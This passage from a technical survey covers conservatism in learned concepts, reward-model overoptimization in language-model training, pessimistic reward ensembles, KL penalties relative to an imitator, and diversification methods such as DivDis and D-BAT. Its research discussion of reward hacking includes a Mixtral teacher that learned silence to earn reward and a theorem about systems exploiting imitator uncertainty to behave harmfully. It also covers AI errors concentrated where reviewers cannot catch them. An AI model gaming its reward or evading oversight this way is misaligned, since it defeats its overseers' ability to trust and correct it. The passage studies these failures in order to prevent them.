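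A few days later, Christiano's *It seems critical to distinguish* (2016) separated two versions of the problem. In one, the designers hope the system will extend the concept from examples as they intended, which Christiano considered hopeless. In the other, a burrito is whatever an actual judging process would accept given enough time, and the system only has to avoid mistakes. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a system that earns reward from this judge can learn it and make only safe burritos, so the designers wouldn't need to build in conservatism.

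Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the system couldn't tamper with and that could detect poisons unknown to its builders. He thought generalizing cautiously from sample burritos was much simpler than defining an ideal standard. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the system. If it checked 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computation on each as the system did and still add only half as much computation as the system itself used, on average. But checking 1% of the burritos after the fact would miss most poisonings. Christiano also suggested judging the steps of a plan before the system takes them.

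A more powerful judge may still not be enough because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, a system can rewrite a stolen novel more easily than a cleverer reader can discover the theft. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more exact requirement, that the judge's score be an efficient estimate of an action's true value relative to the system, so that the system can't expect to gain by exploiting errors in the score. Christiano called this difficulty the biggest open problem for his approach. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that do alignment research, arguing that optimization concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

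Christiano considered it an empirical question which of these problems learning could solve. Yudkowsky worried that the decisive evidence might come too late, because success on test problems that resembled the training problems wouldn't show what a superhuman system would do with new ones. Christiano's approach seems reasonable for a system that people can test safely in the conditions where they will use it. The case for a separate notion of conservatism is stronger when such tests are impossible.

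### Loopholes and ways of counting

A strong enough search may also find something dangerous inside a conservative concept. For the screwdriver concept with an allowed range for each of 100 features, the training set may contain one screwdriver with a very thin shaft, another of very soft steel and a third with a very weak handle. The concept then also allows a screwdriver with all three properties, which might break at the first use, and a search for the cheapest screwdriver would find it. Rules about pairs of features could exclude some bad combinations, but there are 4,950 pairs, and other problems may involve three or more features.

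Arbital acknowledges that a safety measure that everything else depends on must have no such loopholes. It suggests flagging unusual results for the user to check, although the user may miss something. It also suggests treating an instance as exceptional if it is the only one in the concept with the property the search is looking for. But any event the system plans is special in at least one way, since the system planned it.

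Taylor and colleagues were also unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category that exists apart from people's intuitions about particular cases. "As few things as possible" is meaningless without a way of counting, and some ways give strange results. If a designer counts arrangements of atoms, small, cold, crystalline burritos are far fewer than ordinary ones, because heat greatly increases the number of possible arrangements. A rule could accept them all and barely increase its total count, which was one of Taylor's reasons for doubting that a simple measure of size would work. Counting kinds of food might give better results, but the system would first need categories that distinguish avocado from ricin.

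## Pessimistic reward models in language-model training

Language-model training comes closest to a large-scale test of conservatism under optimization. Developers train a model to write answers that score highly under a reward model, which is trained to predict what people like. This tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. One defence is to train several reward models and distrust a high score when their scores differ.

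The learned rule is a *reward model*. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model, usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs a number, gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. Training adjusts the scores so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$$

fits the choices people made, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

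Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ answers and developers keep the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model, based on the *KL divergence*. This is the average strength of the evidence, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that an output from the new model came from that model rather than the original.

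### Too much optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this process goes too far. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which served to train smaller reward models. As optimization against a smaller model continued, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the change in the gold score followed

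$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and data. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance it is back to zero, and the selected answers are no better than the original model's.

Larger reward models and more data improved the gold scores. In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, so the problem is not specific to reward models.

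### Scoring with several reward models

Suppose a developer trains $k$ reward models, $R_1, \dots, R_k$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two conservative ways to combine their scores. One takes the minimum:

$$R_{\min}(x, y) = \min_i R_i(x, y).$$

The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$R_{\lambda}(x, y) = \bar{R}(x, y) - \lambda \, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i} \left( R_i(x, y) - \bar{R}(x, y) \right)^2.$$

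The first rule is the pessimism of Cohen and Hutter's agent, with a few neural networks in place of a large set of world-models. For example, suppose three reward models score two answers to the same question:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Long and flattering | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

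The flattering answer has the higher mean, but the plain one scores higher under both conservative rules. Pessimism gives this protection only when the reward models disagree. If the third model had also given the flattering answer a 9, that answer's mean and minimum would both be 9 and its variance would be zero, so it would rank first under all three rules.

The variance rule also depends on $\lambda$. Below about 0.14, it chooses the flattering answer here. At $\lambda = 1$, it gives that answer a score of −1, although none of the three models scored it below 3. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain this by deriving the rules from a single formula:

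$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta} \right).$$

Here $\beta$ controls how cautious the formula is and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the scaling law. The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. The variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ is exact only if the scores follow a normal distribution. With $\beta = 0.5$, or $\lambda = 1$, the full formula gives the flattering answer a score of 3.55.

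### What the ensemble experiments found

The early evidence was discouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested ensembles whose members all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and in which comparisons each one trained on. When selecting 4,096 training pairs from about 93,000 pairs of summaries, picking those on which the members disagreed most worked no better than picking at random.

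To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose probabilities they knew, so they could measure the ensemble's errors exactly. The correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variance in the errors. They suspected the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

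Coste and colleagues got much better results with ensembles that also shared a pretrained model. They used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had, and trained five smaller ones on the same data with different random seeds. With best-of-$n$ sampling up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. When a random quarter of the training labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between people, the improvement was up to about 75%. In that case, averaging the five models' rewards still led to over-optimization, but the two conservative rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

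Unlike random mistakes, people's mistakes can systematically favour a particular kind of answer. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a system that copied the opening sentences. Its researchers attributed this to labellers under time pressure, who preferred copies because they were quick to check. Reward models trained on such labels would probably all learn to reward copying, whatever their random seeds.

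Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and tried to make the ensemble members differ more. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of the same 16 more than half the time. Such disagreement between models that test equally well is called underspecification. It grew as reinforcement learning moved the language model away from familiar answers.

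With the largest reward models, best-of-$n$ summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the mean score of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their faults. A separate language model used as a judge detected more over-optimization in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum score was generally worse than the alternatives, although it slightly beat the mean for smaller models on one task.

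Some errors survived even in the ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. About 8% of answers in the human data for a chat assistant had a certain list format, but roughly 50% of the assistant's answers had it after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble represents uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that optimization can move far beyond it, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

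### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble can't detect such errors from its own scores. In a simple version of their model, reward model $j$ gives an answer the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_j$ is the model's own error. Disagreement depends only on the $u_j$. If $q$ were three points lower and $c$ three points higher, every score would be the same.

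Adding more models of the same kind helps little. If the errors of $J$ equally accurate models have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as reliable as that of $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$ independent models. For $\rho = 0.5$, five models are as reliable as 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are as reliable as 1.98. To detect the shared error, the developer needs outside information, such as an exact check of the answer.

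Models from different developers should share fewer errors, but combining their ratings does not always produce a reliable reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the average rating from four models by different developers, including the model being trained. That model's accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average rating continued to rise. Because the reward was a mean, the experiment does not show whether using the minimum rating would have prevented the decline.

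Another option is to penalize unfamiliar answers directly. For best-of-$n$ sampling, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts from the reward a multiple of an uncertainty estimate that should be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. This could penalize an answer that every reward model overrates, provided the answer is unusual enough. But it could also penalize a good answer that is unusual, and it might miss the lists. The problem was that the language model wrote so many lists, and a single list is not unusual when 8% of the human data have that format.

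Developers can also use disagreement between reward models to collect better training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, then adds those answers to the training data. This method also misses answers that both reward models wrongly score highly, because it looks for answers on which they differ.

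Some newer methods try to avoid the usual KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic, and reports that language models trained on its scores did better without the penalty than with it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, and reports that this outperformed a KL penalty in several kinds of experiment.

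### Staying close to an imitator

The KL penalty relies on the original model being a safe standard. That model has mostly learned to predict human text, so it imitates people whom the designers may trust at least to avoid certain harmful acts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

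Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 1%. The imitator is still excellent, since the KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A system that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem shows how a system that maximizes reward could exploit this uncertainty. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator with a hypothesis for every computable way the person might behave. Each hypothesis has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on does whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. As in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, earlier data can't distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a fixed share of the weight, which is larger if the event and the reward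 are simple to describe. The construction that made an agent cautious in that theorem here lets a system behave harmfully while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small. If the twins hold one millionth of the imitator's weight, a system can wait for the event and then copy them for the rest of its life with a total divergence of about 14 nats.

More human data would not help much. It would rule out some simple events by including them, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows extremely slowly as data is added.

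Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The system played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies had a positive tone. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to the original model. With 20 nats, the system learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and these empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Staying silent used most of the KL budget at the start, because after a few empty turns the original model also assigned a higher probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the system stayed silent only part of the time. A separate language model rated the original teacher's conversations above those of the 20-nat system 89% of the time, and above those of the 10-nat system 85% of the time.

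A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent throughout even one in 22,000 conversations, so the system was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, which concerns an imitator that no computer could run. The theory predicts that plans with nearly the highest reward will be simple because they are optimal, but silence was simple for a different reason.

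*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model more conservatively on fixed data, by keeping it closer to a reference model, can make it exploit reward errors more when it later learns from new answers.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose measuring how close the system stays to the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as the true model of the person is among those the imitator considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A system that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore at least that close to the person. If this limit leaves no acceptable action, the system asks for help.

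This would restrain a system that could otherwise do much better than people, and nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at scale. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant hypotheses.

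## Training several hypotheses to disagree

An ensemble can reveal an ambiguity only if its members differ, and neural networks trained separately on the same data often learn the same rule. *Diversification* addresses this problem by training several hypotheses that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data. The next step, *disambiguation*, is to choose among them with a little extra information, usually a few labels from a person.

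### Why separately trained networks agree

When several features predict the labels equally well, a neural network tends to learn the simplest one and ignore the rest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this on artificial data where simplicity could be defined exactly, by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using one feature alone. If all the positive examples have high values and all the negative ones have low values, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

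In one test, Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which could predict the label perfectly. When they shuffled the values of the simple feature among the examples, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling all the complex features made almost no difference. The networks relied on the simple feature even when it predicted the label less accurately than the complex ones, so the bias can reduce accuracy on ordinary test data as well.

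In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues measured the effect on an ensemble. They made collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photographed object. In the training data, each of the four was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 networks from different random starting values, repeated this five times, and tested the networks on collages in which only one picture still matched the label. When that picture was the digit, the best network was right 99.7% of the time. When it was any of the others, no network did noticeably better than guessing. Yet when only one of those other three pictures predicted the label during training, the same kind of network reached between 69% and 90% accuracy on it.

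All 32 networks would therefore agree about a collage whose digit indicated one label and whose clothing indicated the other, and their agreement would provide no more evidence than one network's answer. Random starting values probably matter more when several rules are about equally easy to learn. This may be why the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained separately did disagree, although even those shared some errors.

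### Two heads on one network

*Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, introduces a method called DivDis. In their running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the labels don't reveal whether to go by the animal or by the background. The method also requires *target data*, which are unlabelled pictures from the conditions in which people will use the classifier. Some of these should show cows on sand or camels on grass. The method then has five steps:

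1. Build a network with a shared *backbone*, which turns a picture into a list of features, and several small *heads*, each of which turns those features into a probability for every answer. Most of the experiments used two heads.
2. Train every head to fit the labelled pictures, using the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label.
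3. At the same time, run target pictures through the network and penalize each pair of heads for their *mutual information*, a measure of how much one head's answers reveal about the other's.
4. If necessary, add a penalty when a head's answers on the target data have unexpected frequencies, such as 95% cows when half the training labels are camels.
5. After training, rank the target pictures by how much the heads' answers differ. Ask a person to label the most disputed ones, usually 16, and keep the head that gets the most right.

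The loss for training is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss of head $f_i$ on the labelled data and $I$ is the mutual information of two heads on the target data. The last term compares $p_i$, the frequencies of the head's answers on the target data, with the expected frequencies $p$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are for the designer to set. Because the heads share a backbone, extra heads cost little, and one training step takes about twice as much computation as usual because it also processes a batch of target pictures.

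The target data make the search manageable. Infinitely many functions fit the labelled pictures, but DivDis treats two of these functions as the same hypothesis if they give the same answers on every target picture. Hanneke's measure would count "animal" and "background" as the same rule, but DivDis counts them as different if the target data include even one picture of a cow on sand.

### Independence instead of disagreement

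It may seem more natural to reward the heads for giving different answers. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because two heads can disagree about everything and still use the same feature. For two heads with answers $a$ and $b$, mutual information in bits is

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the target data:

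| Target picture | Animal head | Background head | Negation of the animal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Cow |

The animal head and the background head produce each of the four possible pairs of answers a quarter of the time. Each head outputs "cow" half the time, so $p(a)\,p(b)$ is also a quarter, every logarithm is zero, and the heads share 0 bits. The animal head and its negation produce only two pairs, each half the time. Both logarithms are $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$, so these heads share 1 bit, as much as two identical heads would.

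Training discourages a head from reversing all its answers, because a head that was wrong about every cow on grass would have a large loss on the labelled pictures. But a flexible network might learn to tell the target pictures from the training pictures and reverse its answers only on the target pictures.

Mutual information also helps to choose among rules that fit the labels. As with the tanks, four rules are possible: label by the animal, label by the background, say "cow" unless the picture shows a camel on sand, or say "cow" only if it shows a cow on grass. The last two rules disagree on the same two pictures as the first two, so counting disagreements would not favour either pair. But the animal and background rules are the only pair with no mutual information, while the last two rules have about 0.12 bits.

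A head that labels every target picture "cow" shares 0 bits of information with any other head, because its output never varies. The penalty on label frequencies is meant to prevent this. If cows and camels are equally common in the training labels, the penalty for such a head is 1 bit before weighting.

### What the DivDis experiments found

Lee and colleagues started with points on a plane, with one class labelled in the upper left and the other in the lower right, so a vertical or a horizontal boundary could separate them. The target points covered all four quadrants. Two heads learned similar boundaries for about the first 100 training steps and then diverged, one to the vertical boundary and one to the horizontal. Twenty heads restricted to straight lines covered the whole range of lines that fit the labels. In a version with three features, separately trained networks each mixed the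 three about equally, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one feature each.

Harder tests used Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the training data, so that the background predicted the kind of bird perfectly. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handled worst:

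| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| Two networks trained separately, with labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Labels for disputed pictures barely helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both of its networks relied on the background. Such labels are useful only if at least one of the candidates is good.

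When one of the candidates is good, very few labels are enough to identify it. On Waterbirds and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, again with no exceptions in the training data, DivDis with 4 target labels did better than two other methods with 128. One added the labelled target examples to the training data, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. Both had to learn a rule from the labels, whereas DivDis only had to choose between two it had already learned. In a simpler task with pairs of images, one label for an input the heads disagreed on was enough to identify the better head, compared with about 32 labels for inputs picked at random.

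Lee and colleagues also derive a bound for random labels. Suppose there are $N$ heads and the best one's error rate is lower than the next best one's by $\Delta$. To pick the best head with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{2}{\Delta^2} \ln \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

labels. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 36 labels. For 1,000 heads with the same gap, it is 85. Choosing among many hypotheses is therefore cheap, as long as one of them is clearly better than the others.

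About 5% of the pictures in the original Waterbirds training data are exceptions to the shortcut. Several methods can exploit these exceptions, but their designers usually tune the settings using labels for each picture's background, which requires knowing what the shortcut is. With settings tuned by average accuracy instead, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.0%, and the best of three rival methods reached 62.5%. With background labels, the best rival scored 86.7% and DivDis 85.6%. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% either way, while the best rival scored 40.6% without labels for the shortcut and 81.1% with them. DivDis therefore seems most useful when nobody has identified the shortcut. If someone has, a method that uses this knowledge may do better.

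Two medical tests used real datasets without artificial correlations. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in images of lymph node tissue from a hospital that supplied no labelled data. Using about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images.

The second medical test concerned the chest drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The AUC for patients without a drain rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737, while the AUC for patients with one hardly changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. This was a small improvement, and most of the gap between the two groups remained. Lee and colleagues had also selected the target X-rays so that half showed a drain. They could do this only because someone had already discovered that drains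 mattered and marked the images that showed them.

### Training models one after another

Another way to obtain diversity is to train one model normally and then train a second to fit the same labels while contradicting the first elsewhere. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. If the first model gives "cow" a probability $p$ on a target picture and the second gives it $q$, the second model's penalty is

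$$-\ln\big(p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big).$$

With $p = 0.9$, the penalty is about 1.71 if $q$ is also 0.9, and 0.20 if $q$ is 0.1. The search for a second classifier in *Beyond Perturbations* is similar. The two networks don't share a backbone, so the second can learn features that the first discarded.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Suppose an object's colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and the first model uses only colour. If the target data contain mismatched combinations of colour and shape, the best second model uses only shape. The proof depends on those combinations, because without them a model that uses shape would make the same predictions as one that uses colour.

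One experiment used handwritten digits with a different colour for each digit. When the colours became random, an ordinarily trained network was right only 12.3% of the time, while the better of the two D-BAT models reached 90.2%. In a task with a digit beside a photograph of a car or truck, where the photograph determined the correct label, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the target photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. On Camelyon17, D-BAT improved accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and to 88.8% with images from another hospital. On photographs of everyday objects, the gain was within the margin of error.

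Disagreement between D-BAT models can also show when to ask for help. If one model is confident that a picture shows a cow and the other that it shows a camel, their average probability for each animal is close to one half. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five kinds of object and tested them on unfamiliar kinds. Ordinary ensembles often assigned their answers a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. However, the D-BAT ensembles had been trained to disagree on five other kinds of object, so the result is mainly evidence that they can detect novelty, and less that they can find rival interpretations of the labels.

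Teney and colleagues diversify without target data. They use each model's *input gradient*, which measures how its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The penalty for two models $g_1$ and $g_2$ at a training example $x$ is the dot product

$$\nabla g_1(x) \cdot \nabla g_2(x).$$

It is zero if one model responds only to the digit in a collage and the other only to the clothing. With 32 models, each of the four pictures was used by at least some of them. The best accuracies were 95.6% for digits, 81.8% for house numbers, 69.2% for clothing and 61.1% for objects. On photographs of people in activities such as climbing, where the usual setting also predicted the activity, the best of 64 models raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 67.1%.

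Lee and colleagues report that this method found only the digit when they doubled the width and height of the collages, and that it did no better than an ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds. They also report that *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney et al., 2022) reached 82.5% on Camelyon17 with a related method. They don't claim that their own approach, DivDis, is better in every case. Teney and colleagues' method, using up to 96 models, did better than DivDis on the original collages.

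In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues train each new model on features that the earlier ones didn't use. This resembles Arbital's suggestion to block the concept already learned and try again. They report that the resulting models are much more robust to random noise in the inputs, but such noise is a different problem from a shortcut that stops working.

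### When the second hypothesis is also wrong

Whether diversification works depends on details that a designer may not be able to check. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT under varying conditions in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. In every test they assumed that someone would pick the best available hypothesis, so their figures are upper bounds on what disambiguation could achieve.

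They first varied the *spurious ratio* of the target data, the proportion of inputs on which the shortcut and the correct rule agree. On pairs of digits and photographs, D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values, and adjusting the strength of the penalty or the number of hypotheses didn't make up for the loss.

In the cow and camel example, a ratio of 0 means that every target picture shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The animal and background rules disagree on all of these pictures, which is ideal for D-BAT. But because the rules always give opposite answers, their mutual information is 1 bit, the worst possible value for DivDis. At a ratio of 0.5, their mutual information is 0 bits, the best value for DivDis, but D-BAT still tries to make the second model contradict the first on every picture, including cows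 on grass, whose label the training data already determine.

To choose the right method for a set of target data, the designer therefore needs a rough idea of the ratio, but usually can't measure it without knowing the correct rule. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two penalties to match, or trying to collect target data with a suitable ratio.

The choice of network mattered nearly as much. Switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 points, both on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions and on photographs of everyday objects. No combination was best on both collections. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted performance poorly, since the network that scored highest there did much worse than others in every test.

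The best network can also depend on the target data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two shortcuts. A simple fully connected network tends to learn one, and an image network called ResNet18 tends to learn the other. They kept the labelled data fixed and changed only the unlabelled target pictures. With D-BAT, the fully connected network scored 89.2% and ResNet18 scored 56.7% on one set of target data. On the other set, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%. Each network did well only when the target data contradicted the shortcut it had learned first.

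Training more hypotheses didn't help in these experiments. On Waterbirds with the second-best network, D-BAT's best hypothesis had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with either two or five hypotheses. For DivDis, the figure stayed between 48% and 52%, and in a further test DivDis performed worse as the number of hypotheses grew towards 64.

Training many diverse hypotheses does not guarantee that any of them will be accurate on the target inputs. Suppose two target pictures are in doubt and the correct answers are "cow, cow". The other possible answers are "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". Any two of these agree on at most one picture, so they count as diverse, but none gets more than one picture right. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-way classification. With 1,000 target inputs, there can be 1,999 hypotheses that all fit the training data and do no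 better than guessing on the target inputs, even though any two of them agree on at most half of those inputs.

Diversification therefore works only if the network already tends towards the right rule, even if it tends more strongly towards others. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this, describing D-BAT as a search for the best hypothesis among the few simplest ones. This is a weaker assumption than relying on the simplest hypothesis alone, but it is still a demanding form of realizability. Being able to represent the correct rule is not enough, because the rule must also be easy enough to learn that training finds it within the first few attempts.

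### Larger collections and recent work

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried diversification on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. They adapted D-BAT and DivDis to ensembles of five models and counted how many different answers each ensemble gave per photograph. The penalties produced almost no diversity. On slightly corrupted photographs, the D-BAT and DivDis ensembles each averaged 1.04 different answers, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble.

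Their own method needs no target data. Instead, it encourages pairs of models to disagree on the training photographs that the ensemble currently gets most wrong. To save computation, it compares only one random pair at a time and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, five such models combined were right 43.0% of the time, compared with 39.9% for an ordinary ensemble, 37.8% for D-BAT and 36.3% for DivDis. With 50 models, the new method reached 50.6%.

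More disagreement is not always more informative. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted photographs, the five models also gave five different answers to ordinary photographs, so a system that asked for help at every disagreement would always ask. A version suited to detecting unfamiliar categories gave an average of 1.4 different answers on ordinary photographs and more than 4 on unfamiliar ones. Some of the disputed pictures were ambiguous in the relevant sense, such as a drawing labelled "cowboy hat" for which "comic book" would also have been a reasonable answer.

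Training on hard examples can fail to find rival hypotheses, because the training data may contain no photographs that separate them. If all the labelled cows are on grass, they may be easy to classify, and the models have no cow on sand to disagree about.

Some more recent work addresses shortcuts by adding informative training data instead of keeping several hypotheses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested two models that process both images and text. Training on more kinds of misleading correlation improved their accuracy on kinds absent from training, but reduced it on images without such correlations. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses shortcuts in learning from people's preferences by using ties, which are pairs of answers with no winner. A tie between a long answer and a short one, for example, is evidence that length alone doesn't make an answer better. On test data where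 the misleading features carried no information, accuracy was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 unselected ties and 80.2% with 100 ties selected for the purpose. Using all the available ties reduced accuracy on data like the original training set from 86.0% to 84.2%. Both approaches still required someone to collect examples that break the correlation.

### What a person has to supply

DivDis and D-BAT can't separate two rules unless the rules disagree on some of the target data. If every cow in the target data is on grass and every camel on sand, the animal and background rules give identical answers, and no penalty can distinguish them. A few exceptions may not be enough. When one target picture in ten breaks the correlation, the two rules share about 0.53 bits of information. When one in a thousand does, they share 0.99 bits, nearly as much as two copies of the same rule. Learning the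 rival rule then reduces the penalty by only about 0.01 bits, which training could easily miss. This is a serious limitation for safety because the rarest cases may also be the most harmful.

Designers can collect more of the unusual cases, as Lee and colleagues did with the X-rays. But if they already know which cases to collect, they have found the ambiguity themselves, and the method only helps them resolve it. The method is more valuable when the target data happen to contain enough exceptions without anyone looking for them, as may have been true of Camelyon17's images from a new hospital.

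The labels must also reflect what the designers intend. Random mistakes do little damage. If two heads disagree about 16 pictures, one head is right about all of them, and the labeller makes a random mistake one time in five, most of the labels will match the wrong head less than 1% of the time. Systematic mistakes are much worse. For example, the positive labels on some X-rays taken after treatment could favour a head that detects drains. Enough of these labels would lead the designers to keep the wrong head.

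Inspecting what each head responds to can reduce the number of labels needed to choose between them. For images that paired a digit with a photograph, Lee and colleagues mapped the regions that influenced each head's answer. One head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, so a person who knew which was relevant could choose without labelling any target data. This works when the features are visible in different parts of an image. It would be harder if both rules depended on the same region, or if a person couldn't recognize the feature.

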